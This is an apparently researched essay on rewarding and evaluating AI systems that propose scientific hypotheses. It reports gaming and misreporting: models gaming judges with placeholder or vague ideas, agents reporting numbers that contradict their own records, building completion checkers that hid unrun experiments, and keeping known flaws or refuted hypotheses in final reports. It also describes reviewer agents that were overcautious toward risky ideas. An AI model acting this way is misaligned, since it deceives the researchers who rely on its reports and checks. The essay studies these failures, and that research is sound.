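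The gap in the table compares averages, so overconfidence about some claims could cancel out underconfidence about others. The developer should also check groups of claims with similar stated probabilities, as Damani and colleagues did. Before testing begins, the experts need to reject any hypothesis without a usable refuting result, so that a vague claim doesn't count as true just because no result could contradict it.

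The warning tests whether a model can separate its choice of hypotheses from its estimate of how likely each one is. When mistakes have serious consequences, a sensible scientist looks for likelier hypotheses, and the average probability of the well-judged model's hypotheses rises from 20% to 50%. But those consequences are not evidence about the compound, so the model should still give the receptor hypothesis 5%. The timid model wrongly lowers its estimate to 1%, and the reckless model ignores the warning.

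A model could also respond to the warning by adding "may" and "in some patients" to the same ideas. The experts would then give its claims higher probabilities, and in the table it would look like the well-judged model. To tell the two apart, the developer has to compare the refuting results the model gave before and after the warning. If "a fall of less than 30% in two weeks" has become "no effect in any patient", the model has made its claim vaguer without improving the hypothesis.

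## What training reward would favour risky ideas that turn out true?

A developer who wants bold, true hypotheses could reward a model for each improbable claim that survives a test. But someone would have to judge how improbable each claim was and then test it, and a training run may need scores for tens of thousands of ideas. Most developers have therefore used substitutes that are easier to compute, such as how much an idea differs from earlier papers or how many citations it might attract.

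Some of them used the score to train a model. Others left the model unchanged and used the scores only to guide a search, with a program deciding which idea to develop next or which instructions to keep. Both uses can lead to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the developer wanted.

### Distance from earlier papers

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a very simple novelty reward. For each research question, a program finds four related papers online and compares their embeddings with that of the model's idea. If the average similarity is s, the idea's innovation score is

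10 × (1 − s),

limited to the range from 0 to 10. The model earns one point if the score is above 5, which means an average similarity below 0.5. It earns another point for using the required format.

The laboratory trained Qwen3-8B with this reward on the questions it had to answer, and the average novelty score of its ideas rose from 49.36 to 62.06. One question was how to predict the three-dimensional structure of RNA. Before training, the model suggested joining two existing tools. Afterwards, it proposed a two-branch network, a physics engine that could be trained along with it, and a module for estimating uncertainty. The later answer is more specific, but nobody built either system, so we don't know which would work better.

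An idea earns the novelty point just by differing from four papers. The threshold helps a little, since an idea with a similarity of 0.1 earns no more than one with 0.49, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the idea is true or even relevant. The paper warns that optimising for novelty alone risks producing implausible ideas, and recommends adding rewards for rigour and feasibility.

### Agreement with an accepted paper

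LLM judges are unreliable at assessing novelty, so *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) used them to judge similarity instead. A language model extracted the research question, without its solution, from each of a set of accepted machine-learning papers. The model in training, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, was given only the question and proposed a method. The reward was 1 if a judge decided that the idea matched the core of the paper's method, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used only papers that appeared after the model's training data ended, so that it could not recall the answers.

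The model found many ways to exploit its judges. It wrote very long ideas, ideas full of irrelevant detail, and ideas vague enough to fit almost any paper. Its strangest trick was to write a placeholder, such as "... the answer part ...", instead of an idea. The judge, which had the paper's abstract, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that it matched the abstract, and awarded the point.

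Salimi and colleagues tried more than 50 prompts for the judge. When they required ideas to cover a list of methodological elements, the model could exploit the judge by meeting the requirement only partly. When they counted matching keywords, the judge missed deeper differences between methods. In their final version, two copies of a language model break the paper and the idea into parts and debate whether they match, and a third copy gives the verdict.

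Seven experts labelled 177 ideas to test the judges. Every idea the debating judge approved was a real match, giving it a precision of 1.00, compared with 0.85 for a judge that answered in a single step. But the debating judge recognised only 30% of the real matches. The researchers accepted this because they thought rewarding a bad idea did more harm than missing a good one.

The judge's perfect precision is based on few approvals. The reported accuracy and recall imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were real matches and that the judge approved about 17 of them. Even with no mistakes in 17 approvals, the true error rate could be as high as 16%. The researchers also used the same 177 ideas to choose between judges. Even their smaller set of 320 training questions would give the model 38,400 chances to find a weakness in the judge, because their listed settings include eight ideas per question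 and 15 passes.

Experts then rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model scored higher than the untrained one for novelty (3.43 vs. 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 vs. 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 vs. 3.29). The trained model wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it rated most novel, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

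This reward teaches a model to predict what other researchers did. An idea better than the published one gets no reward, and a paper can be accepted without showing anything that experts had thought unlikely. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may favour proposals that resemble well-known work.

### Originality, feasibility and relevance

Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, combined several scores so that novelty alone would not be enough. "Night science" is the loose, intuitive exploration that accompanies orderly testing. Their models received the title of a National Science Foundation grant and had up to five steps to develop a research proposal. At each step, a model could search the literature, stage a debate between imagined researchers, challenge an assumption, write or stop. For each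 of the first three actions, it also chose how adventurous to be.

The reward was

(precedence + feasibility + relevance) / 3,

where precedence means distance from earlier work. A language model gave the scores, using related papers to judge precedence and feasibility. Precedence and relevance were averages over all the ideas in a proposal, but feasibility was the score of the least feasible phase, since one impossible phase can ruin a project.

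Kargupta and colleagues trained Qwen models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. For comparison, they had GPT-5.1 reconstruct a plausible research plan for each funded project from its abstract, results and publications. GPT-5.1 rated the smaller trained model's proposals more original than these plans 56% of the time, up from 3% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. A model that predicts citations ranked the proposals above the plans 30% of the time, up from less than 1%. The proposals also became more varied, with the effective number of kinds of idea rising from 5.2 to 6.6 out of a possible 7.

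The equal weights allow reward hacking. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1. A proposal that scores 1 for precedence, 1 for relevance and 0.3 for feasibility gets a reward of 0.77, while one that scores 0.7 on everything gets 0.70. The model can therefore get a higher reward for an original plan that would probably fail for practical reasons. Using the lowest feasibility score among a plan's phases also encourages the model to propose fewer phases, because an extra phase can lower that score but never raise it.

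In another version, the researchers also rewarded each step for opening a new direction and for contributing to the final proposal. The smaller model's originality rate rose to 62%, but its rate for predicted citations fell to 26% and its ideas became less varied. When asked how to improve online lectures, this version proposed inserting deliberate errors for students to find. The idea is distinctive, but the proposal supported it with numbers that nobody could verify, and a judge that reads only the proposal may take them as a sign of rigour.

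### Predicted citations

Citations at least reflect what researchers did with an idea. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used 2.1 million papers to build 720,341 pairs, each matching two papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Their best model, with 30 billion parameters, picked correctly in 82.7% of new pairs, up from 69.7% before training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4's 81.6%. An answer counted only if it stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the papers. On papers from 2025, after the training period, the model was right 83.1% of the time.

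Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters and an accuracy of 77.3%, to train models that propose follow-up ideas. The model writes a group of G ideas for one paper, and the judge compares every pair. The reward for an idea is its win rate,

number of wins / (G − 1).

In a group of eight ideas, one that beats five of the other seven earns a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. If every comparison has one winner, the average reward in a group is always 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are, so the model can only learn which of its own ideas the judge prefers.

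A majority of three leading language models preferred the larger trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the reward came from an ordinary language model not trained on citations, the figure was 73.0%, so the citation data explain only part of the improvement. Nobody tested whether the ideas were true.

A reward based on citations could teach a model to favour fashionable topics. Matching papers by field and date reduces this risk, but a crowded topic can still attract more citations than a neglected one in the same subfield. In one example, the judge correctly preferred a paper on a training algorithm to one on generating training data. Its reasoning included broad relevance and "citation momentum", which are sensible grounds for predicting citations but don't show whether a paper is right.

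The judge learned more than which topics are popular and which researchers are famous. Training still improved its accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when the two papers had similar topics or a link to the same researcher. It also picked the paper with better peer-review scores 88.5% of the time, and the one with more online attention 86.3% of the time. All these measures depend on what appeals to readers, so a persuasive false claim could do well on all of them. A paper that others cite mainly to refute would also count as a success.

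Training a judge on citations could help or hurt bold ideas. Shi and Evans found that surprising combinations of topics were more likely than others to become highly cited, so the judge might learn to reward some kinds of surprise. But Tong and colleagues note that some influential papers receive few citations at first, and a judge trained on early counts would give them low scores. This could get worse if many laboratories pursued the ideas that one judge scored highly. Their papers would cite one another, and the next judge would be trained on citations that seemed to confirm the first judge's scores.

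### A change of belief

A system that can run experiments can be rewarded based on their results, rather than on a guess about how readers will react. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model explore a dataset without a research question. The model proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it and reads the results. The reward is based on Bayesian surprise, which measures how much the results change the model's own belief about the hypothesis.

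To measure that belief, the system asks the model many times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them. Suppose it asks ten times on each occasion. If the model answers "true" k times before the test, the system represents its belief by a Beta distribution,

Beta(1 + k, 11 − k),

which has a mean of (1 + k)/12. Two "true" answers give Beta(3, 9) and a mean of 0.25. After the test, the system adds the new answers to the old ones. If all ten are now "true", the distribution becomes Beta(13, 9), with a mean of 13/22, or 0.59. The mean has crossed 0.5, so the hypothesis counts as a surprise and earns 1. If only seven of the new answers were "true", the mean would be 10/22, or 0.45, and the hypothesis would earn nothing.

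Agarwal and colleagues used this reward to steer a search, not to train a model. The search moves through a tree in which each new hypothesis builds on earlier results. It favours branches that have produced many surprises but also returns to those it has rarely visited. On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods.

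People with master's degrees or doctorates in science, engineering or mathematics then rated hypotheses from four of the datasets. They were surprised by 67% of those the search had found using Bayesian surprise, which measures a change in belief. When the researchers instead rewarded hypotheses that the model rated as surprising when asked directly, the share was only 11%. Most of the raters were probably not specialists in the datasets, but those who knew the subject well were surprised by a similar share of the hypotheses found using Bayesian surprise, 62%.

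This reward is just as high for a refuted belief as for a risky idea that turns out true, so it does not specifically favour the latter. If the model answers "true" nine times out of ten before a test and never afterwards, the mean falls from 0.83 to 0.45 and the hypothesis gets a reward of 1. Most of the surprises in the experiment were of this kind. Learning that a common belief is false can be very useful, but a system could also collect these rewards by proposing conventional claims that happen to fail in one dataset. To favour improbable ideas that turn out true, a developer could reward only hypotheses whose mean rises past 0.5.

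A result can also be surprising only because the model is ignorant. A model that never learned that smoking causes lung cancer would earn a reward for discovering it. During a search this only wastes effort, but training on the reward could do more damage. If the same model supplies the "before" answers, it can increase its reward by giving wrong ones. Using a separate, fixed model to measure belief would remove that incentive, though the model in training could still earn rewards by finding gaps in the fixed model's knowledge.

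A faulty analysis can change a belief as easily as a discovery can. Annotators checked 175 hypotheses from one dataset and found that 98% of the tests did what the system had planned. But a correctly run test can still produce a false positive by chance. If all 500 hypotheses about a dataset were false and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, about 25 would appear true. A search for surprises will tend to pick these out, so its best finds need a second test on new data.

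### More truths than expected

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, measured surprise against other models' beliefs and counted only claims that were true. Their score, excess truth, is

R = Σ(T − π),

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the probability that a calibrated panel gave the claim beforehand. If the panel gives each of ten claims a 90% chance and nine are true, R is 9 − 9, or 0. If it gives each a 20% chance and four are true, R is 4 − 2, or +2. If only one of those is true, R is −1.

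The pharmacologist's three possible answers would have these scores:

| Answer | Panel's probability | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects inflammation | 90% | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| Lowers the protein | 50% | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Receptor hypothesis | 5% | +0.95 | −0.05 |

If the panel's probabilities are right, every answer has an expected score of 0, so a model can't gain by stating truisms, as it can under the Brier score, or just by being bold. It gains when it has evidence that the panel lacks. If that evidence raises the probability of the receptor hypothesis from the panel's 5% to 15%, proposing the hypothesis has an expected score of 0.15 − 0.05, or +0.10.

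To calculate R exactly, Yang and Shi had to be able to check every claim, so they used tables of completed machine-learning experiments. One table, NAS-Bench-201, covers small image-recognition networks. A typical claim is that changing one part of a network helps more when another part has a certain setting. They counted a claim as true if the difference was in the stated direction and at least 2 percentage points on each of three sets of images. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 were true. Other language models estimated the probability of each claim without seeing the table, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to fit how often such claims were true.

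They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the instructions and steps that another model followed, and kept the versions that scored well, without training any model. In one version, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was instructed to draft 30 claims and then, in a separate step, keep ten that it rated at least 55% likely but predicted other models would rate below 50%.

In 24 new runs, this procedure scored an R of 2.87 per run, compared with 1.10 for asking directly for ten claims. Precision also rose, from 0.79 to 0.83. The higher R seems to have come from the second step, in which Sonnet chose ten claims from the drafts, because choosing ten at random from the same drafts gave only 1.32. The gain disappeared when the researchers told Sonnet to keep the claims most likely to be true. At least in this setting, a developer can therefore make a model's claims more surprising without making them less accurate.

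The evidence is weaker than the size of the gain suggests. Only 93 of the 240 claims that Sonnet kept were distinct, because the same claims came up in several runs. Without the ten claims that contributed most, the gain over the original direct runs fell to 0.07. Allowing for the repetition widened the 90% interval for the gain from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. When Yang and Shi also replaced the panel's estimates with Sonnet's own earlier ones, the gain was no longer clearly above zero.

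Only 1.04 of the 1.77 came from credit for true claims. The rest came from avoiding false ones, mostly claims that narrowly missed the 2-point threshold. The largest single contribution came from avoiding a claim that missed it by 0.07 points on one set of images. Asking directly for claims often produced this one, and because the panel had given it a 97% chance of being true, each appearance lowered the score by nearly a full point.

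It is also unclear how Sonnet made its choices. When questioned separately, it rated only 27% of the claims it had kept as at least 55% likely to be true, compared with 45% of those it had dropped, so it apparently wasn't following its instructions literally. The researchers confirmed the procedure with only one model and one table. Applying the same rule to claims from GPT-6 Astra helped on NAS-Bench-201 but not on a second table, which covers training settings for a different kind of network.

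An error in the measure can also look like a discovery. In the first version of their study, Yang and Shi asked the panel only for the probability that a difference would be positive, and subtracted it from 100% to get the probability of a negative one. The panel thought most differences did not exist, so it gave low probabilities to positive ones. As a result, every true negative claim looked expected and could earn no credit, although more than half of the true claims were negative. Letting Claude models read experimental results before proposing claims seemed to help, mainly because they then proposed more positive claims. This improvement had passed three rounds of tests planned in advance, but most of it disappeared when the researchers asked the panel about all the possible outcomes.

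### How many failures to allow

Yang and Shi also had Opus optimise a version for an LLM judge's ratings of novelty and quality. The ratings rose, but precision fell by 46% to 68%, depending on the model and the table. When Opus wrote the claims for NAS-Bench-201, precision fell from 0.87 to 0.28. The new instructions banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious", and these were the kinds most often true.

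Excess truth alone would not always have revealed the problem. With GPT-6 Astra on NAS-Bench-201, this version raised R by 1.04 while precision fell from 0.69 to 0.26. This can happen because a false claim lowers R only slightly if the panel already doubted it. Suppose a model makes ten claims that the panel gives a 90% chance of being true, and seven are true. Its R is 7 − 9, or −2. If it switches to ten claims that the panel gives a 10% chance, and one is true, its R rises to 0 even though it knows no more than the panel. A model that is overconfident about familiar subjects can therefore raise its score by making unlikely claims about things it knows nothing about.

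To prevent this, Yang and Shi counted a gain in R as an improvement only if precision stayed at or above 80% of its level when the model answered directly. Sonnet's direct answers had a precision of 0.79, so the floor was about 0.63. The draft-and-keep procedure passed easily, but the version optimised for the judge failed.

Setting the precision floor means deciding how much risk to accept. When GPT-6 Astra read the results of 100 cheap experiments before making its claims, R rose by 1.60 but precision fell from 0.69 to 0.50, or 72% of its earlier level. Under Yang and Shi's rule, this did not count as an improvement. It would have counted with a floor of 70%, though the size of the gain in R also depended on how they calibrated the panel.

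A floor can also exclude the hypotheses that a laboratory would most like to have. Consider two invented sets of ten claims, with a test cost of 2 per claim:

| | Familiar claims | Long shots |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's probability for each | 70% | 10% |
| Number true | 8 | 4 |
| Excess truth | +1 | +3 |
| Precision | 80% | 40% |
| Value of each true claim | 5 | 50 |
| Total gain after testing | +20 | +180 |

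A floor of 63% would reject the long shots, although they are worth nine times as much. The break-even rule for testing is a better way to choose a floor. If a test takes 2 units of resources and a true claim is worth 50, testing is worthwhile at any precision above 4%. If the test takes 40 units, precision has to be above 80%. A floor suited to clinical trials would therefore be far too strict for conjectures that a computer can check in seconds. Excess truth gives equal credit to true claims that the panel thought equally likely, however useful they are, so a developer who cares about usefulness has to account for it separately.

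### Rewards from real experiments

Running an experiment for every idea avoids the need for a judge. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Chenglei Si and colleagues built a system that turns a language model's ideas into code and runs them on graphics processors. The ideas addressed two machine learning problems, and the reward was measured performance. An evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the most successful ideas, cut the time needed to pretrain a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 and raised accuracy on a post-training task from 48.0% to 69.4%.

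The researchers then trained a model on the same kind of reward, with less success. The average idea improved but the best ideas did not, because the model settled on simple changes that reliably worked. Because the reward came from real experiments, it didn't depend on a judge that could be easily fooled, but it still gave the model a reason to be cautious.

Rewarding the average result can discourage risky ideas even if each experiment is perfect. Suppose a small adjustment has a 90% chance of an improvement worth 1, and an unusual idea has a 5% chance of an improvement worth 10. The adjustment earns 0.9 on average and the unusual idea earns 0.5, so training favours the adjustment. But a laboratory that tests ten ideas and keeps one needs the best result to be good, not the average. Ten independent unusual ideas have a 40% chance of at least one success, so the best of them is worth 4.0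 on average, while the best of ten adjustments is worth at most 1. Rewarding the best idea in a group would therefore reverse the preference. This reward ignores any losses from the other nine ideas, so it would make sense only where those losses are small.

Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom describe a related problem among human scientists in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024). A scientific community can't directly see how hard its members work or how risky their projects are, so when a project fails, it can't tell whether the idea was risky or the scientist was lazy. To encourage effort, the community rewards results. Scientists need a reliable income, so they choose safe projects that will prove they have been working. Very large prizes for major discoveries could draw them towards riskier projects, but would also make their incomes less secure. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that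 because scientists largely set their own rewards, they will choose a system that encourages less risk-taking than would be best for scientific progress.

Gross and Bergstrom's argument assumes that researchers are averse to risk and that their effort is hard to observe. Both assumptions mostly fail for language models. A model doesn't depend on its reward for a living, and reinforcement learning generally aims for the highest average reward, so a 5% chance of a reward of 100 counts the same as a certain reward of 5. The developer can also see much of the model's effort by reading its searches, code and drafts, and so doesn't have to treat every failure as a sign of low effort. Developers can therefore offer large rewards for rare successes without the hardship that Gross and Bergstrom describe for human researchers.

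But the way developers score success can still discourage risk. Many give a reward of 1 for any success, so a major discovery gets no more reward than a minor one. Risky ideas fail often, and the model then gets no larger reward to make up for those failures.

Larger rewards for success may not solve the problem either. The training method that Tong and colleagues used subtracts the group's average reward from each idea's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one idea in a group of eight succeeds and the rest earn 0, its adjusted reward is about 2.6 whether the success is worth 1 or 100, because the standard deviation also grows a hundredfold. The size of the reward matters only when successes in the same group earn different amounts.

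Rare successes are also hard to learn from. If each idea has a 5% chance of success, a group of eight contains no success 66% of the time. Every idea then gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that group. Larger groups would help, but they need more experiments.

Completed experiments that the model has not seen, like those Igoe and colleagues used, could ease this shortage. A developer could let a model choose which claims to make about the hidden results, ask a panel how probable each claim is before revealing the results, and reward excess truth weighted by the value of each claim. Producing thousands of scores would then require little more than computing time. The panel would need to know the field well, or the model would earn credit for repeating what specialists already believe. And the model could earn rewards only for claims about experiments that someone had already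 thought worth running, which excludes many of the boldest hypotheses.

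## Do AI systems drop a hypothesis when the evidence refutes it?

A laboratory can tolerate testing many false hypotheses only if it drops the ones that fail. Suppose a system tests its hypotheses with experiments that have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. It records every hypothesis that passes, but also explains away 30% of the failures and records those hypotheses. The table gives the share of recorded hypotheses that are true.

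| Prior probability | Drops every failure | Keeps 30% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 96% |
| 5% | 46% | 12% |

Failing to drop refuted hypotheses badly damages the bold system's record, because three-quarters of that record would then be hypotheses that had failed their test. It barely harms the cautious system, most of whose hypotheses are true whatever the tests find.

### How often agents revise their beliefs

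In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined how AI agents reason as well as what they conclude. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on problems from eight scientific domains. Each model worked inside one of two scaffolds, the programs that pass a model's requests to its tools and return the results.

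Four of the domains mainly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. Three required forming and testing hypotheses: working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identifying the metals dissolved in a solution by adding reagents, and inferring a hidden network of resistors from electrical measurements. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell in between.

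The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in 626 runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments, and then draw links between them. A hypothesis with no link to a test counted as an untested claim. A result with no link to any later step counted as ignored evidence. The team found that

- 68% of runs contained ignored evidence;
- 53% contained an untested claim, rising to 63% in the domains that required hypotheses;
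- 71% contained no revision of any hypothesis;
- 26% contained a revision prompted by contrary evidence.

These percentages are shares of runs, not of hypotheses. A run with thirty results counts as ignoring evidence if the agent left one unused. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used its tools most, had the highest rate of ignored evidence, at 81%, while GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest, at 35%. The 26% is also a share of all runs, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's first idea, so it doesn't mean agents kept 74% of refuted hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of its runs and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, and some runs may have contained both.

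The labelling could also exaggerate the problem. Claude was instructed to omit any link it was unsure of, and a missing link makes evidence look ignored. Three experts reviewed 25 of the runs and agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels, but they appear to have rated only the labels it produced, so their review would not reveal links it had left out.

### A molecule that didn't fit

One of the unresolved contradictions is hard to attribute to the labelling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a compound from several spectra. In one of them, each signal comes from a group of hydrogen atoms, and the signal's size shows how many there are. The agent proposed an isopropyl ester, which has two identical CH₃ groups at one end, and simulated its spectrum. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogens at position 1.46, but the real one had a signal from only three, at 1.43.

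The agent noticed the difference and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations "are approximations and can have errors".

A simulation can easily misplace a signal by a few hundredths, but the six hydrogens follow from the structure of the isopropyl group, so imprecision can't explain why the real compound has three. The agent kept its hypothesis by blaming the simulation, and it never tested that explanation. It could have simulated a compound whose spectrum was already known, or looked for a structure with a single CH₃ group in that position.

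To find out whether better guidance would help, Ríos-García and colleagues started some agents partway through an earlier successful run. In the procedural domains, one or two correct steps improved the results. In molecular structure, chemical analysis and synthesis planning, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The researchers conclude that developers will have to train models to reason better, because changing the scaffold has little effect. However, they tried only two simple scaffolds, and all three models are now old.

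### Finding a flaw and leaving it in

Newer models also fail to act on contrary evidence, even when they describe it accurately. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of eight agents 100 research tasks based on published papers. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each task, the agent received the background and an unsolved problem, then had to plan a study, run it in code, write a report and review its own work. An AI judge searched the reports, code, data and logs of all 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure.

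In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw but delivered the work without fixing it, which was the most common failure. In 60.8%, it acknowledged counterevidence in its analysis but ignored it in its conclusions.

One agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting how much energy a building's heating and cooling would need. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, although the agent noted that more than 60% was typical. In its self-review, the agent called its headline finding "uninterpretable". It then opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure anyway, even though retraining the network or adding a simple baseline would have taken very little work.

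On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge found 81% of the failures the experts had found, and 85% of the failures it reported matched theirs. These figures are averages over all 45 kinds of failure. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the results for the group that includes unfixed flaws, because deciding whether an agent responded adequately takes more judgement than spotting a false number. The 82.5% figure is therefore less certain than the averages suggest.

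They suggest a simple remedy for cases like the energy forecast. If an agent calls its own result uninterpretable, the surrounding program could reject the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. They did not test this, and it wouldn't help an agent that never considers a rival explanation, because its review would contain nothing for the program to act on.

### Checks that are too easy to pass

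Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested AI agents on problems with no published answer. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15. None of the 135 papers they wrote met every condition, and 114 failed integrity checks. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records.

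The team then read the full records of 64 attempts. In 58, the agent had checked its work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. It then built a completion checker from the program's schedule instead of the original plan, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. An agent that judges its own hypothesis similarly risks repeating the mistake it should catch.

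In 34 attempts, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but did not go back to fix it. Some of this behaviour is what a bold research programme needs. In one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method did worse than the existing one on all three materials used to test whether it generalised. After trying many times to improve the method, it wrote a paper that reported these shortfalls. It had failed the assignment, but the paper would be useful to a scientist who wants to know whether a risky idea worked.

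Honest reporting seems to be improving quickly. Claude Opus 5 reported numbers that contradicted its records in 14 of 15 papers. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in five, GPT-5.6 Sol in three and GPT-6 Astra in none. GPT-6 Astra judged every paper, including its own, so its perfect score should be checked independently. The improvement between the two Claude models doesn't have this problem, because neither model judged its own papers.

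### Refutations that refute nothing

An agent that announces its hypothesis has failed can be as biased as one that announces success. In a case that Fei and colleagues classify as confirmation bias, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used data it had simulated to test whether any model could detect slipping with more than 85% accuracy. No model did, and the agent reported in its headline that the hypothesis was "refuted".

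In an earlier version of the simulation, with larger slips, accuracy had reached 100%. The agent then made the slips much smaller and the signal noisy. In its report, it called it "plausible" that its data was harder than real data, but dismissed the possibility with three arguments that did not address it. Making the simulation harder was reasonable, since the first version may have been too easy, but the result then depended on a difficulty the agent had chosen. Without comparing the simulation with real slips, the agent could not know whether it had refuted the hypothesis.

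Another agent, running on MiniMax-M3, tested a method for teaching robots to grasp objects. The original researchers had reported success rates of 82% to 91%. The agent shrank the images from 4,056 × 3,040 pixels to 64 × 64 and trained for 12 passes through the data instead of 139. The robot failed every simulated attempt, and the agent declared the hypothesis "falsified in its strong form".

This mistake is especially likely with bold hypotheses, which often need unfamiliar methods that fail on the first attempt. People already doubt these hypotheses, so few will question a negative result. Fei and colleagues don't report how often agents reach unsound refutations, but rewarding agents for abandoning hypotheses could make such refutations more common.

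### Too excited and too timid

*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in both directions within one system. Agon is a set of AI agents that develop ideas, run experiments and write papers. Some agents produce the work and others criticise it. The researchers used it in more than ten fields over about three months.

Some agents overinterpreted very weak evidence. They treated a quick trial of five attempts at a robot task as a finished result. In another case, a model's training error fell from 0.37 to 0.09 and the agent reported that the model was learning, although its success rate on the task was still zero. Agents also explained away bad results. When a programming error made a search pursue the worst option at every step, the agent invented a plausible theory about its exploration strategy and never checked the scores that would have revealed the error.

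The agents that reviewed ideas had the opposite fault. They gave low scores to proposals that would probably fail but would matter greatly if they succeeded. The agents that revised the proposals made this worse by accepting every criticism. In one case, a reviewer had read only the abstract of an earlier paper and wrongly claimed that the paper already contained the idea. The revising agent changed the idea without checking this claim, and after several rounds it had become a safe and uninteresting benchmark, even though nobody had tested the original idea.

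Agents also abandoned ideas after a single failed experiment, when a programming mistake was the more likely explanation. How much a failure should lower the probability of a hypothesis depends on how often the same failure would occur if the hypothesis were true. Suppose the pharmacologist's compound binds to the receptor, so the receptor hypothesis now has a 33% chance of being true, but a trial then finds no fall in the protein. If the hypothesis were false, a trial would give this result 95% of the time. If the trial would miss a real effect only 5% of the time, the probability drops to about 3%, and keeping the hypothesis would be stubborn. But if most patients forgot their capsules, so that the trial would miss a real effect 80% of the time, the probability drops only to 30%, and keeping the hypothesis would be sensible.

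To counter the reviewers' caution, Sun and colleagues had them rate an idea's likelihood of success separately from its impact if it succeeded, then look up the score in a fixed table:

| Likelihood | Exceptional impact | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Medium | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Low | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

In the table, an unlikely idea with exceptional impact gets the same score as a likely one with medium impact. This resembles the expected-value rule for choosing tests, although the table ignores their cost. The researchers don't report whether using the table led to better projects, and they are inconsistent about the reviewers' conservatism, listing it once as something a change of prompt can fix and once as "not currently addressed". They also describe the faults they saw without giving failure rates, so we can't tell whether excitement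 or timidity is more common.

### Recording beliefs before and after a test

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, tried to improve how agents revise hypotheses by making them record their revisions. Under their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, an agent that proposes a hypothesis must enter it in a permanent register, along with a prior probability and an observation the hypothesis predicts. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence that it certifies as sound. It can mark a hypothesis as supported once the probability reaches 80%, or as refuted once the probability falls to 20%. An agent that can't test a hypothesis further can shelve it, but must give a reason.

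They tested the protocol with GPT-5.5 on three questions about crystals. In each, the agent had to find out which crystal structures a fixed simulation program favoured for a family of compounds, and explain why. According to the register, the agent gave up ideas of its own. It gave a textbook explanation, based on how the atoms' electrons are arranged, a 50% chance of being right, then lowered the figure to 14% after testing it. A revised explanation started at 58% and fell to 18%. By the end, the agent had marked every hypothesis in all three tasks as supported, refuted or shelved.

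On one of the questions, the researchers compared the protocol with an ordinary planning agent, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, evidence led directly to a belief update 78% of the time. But only the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording such updates, so we would expect it to record more of them. The protocol made the agent's reasoning much easier to check, but we don't know whether it made the reasoning better, because the researchers did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions.

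The agent could also favour hypotheses it already rated as likely, because it chose every probability and certified its own evidence. When it merged several hypotheses into one, the average prior was 81%, already above the threshold for support. No hypothesis that began above 70% ended below 50%. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that either those hypotheses deserved their high priors or the agent didn't test them hard enough, and they suggest having an independent agent review the evidence.

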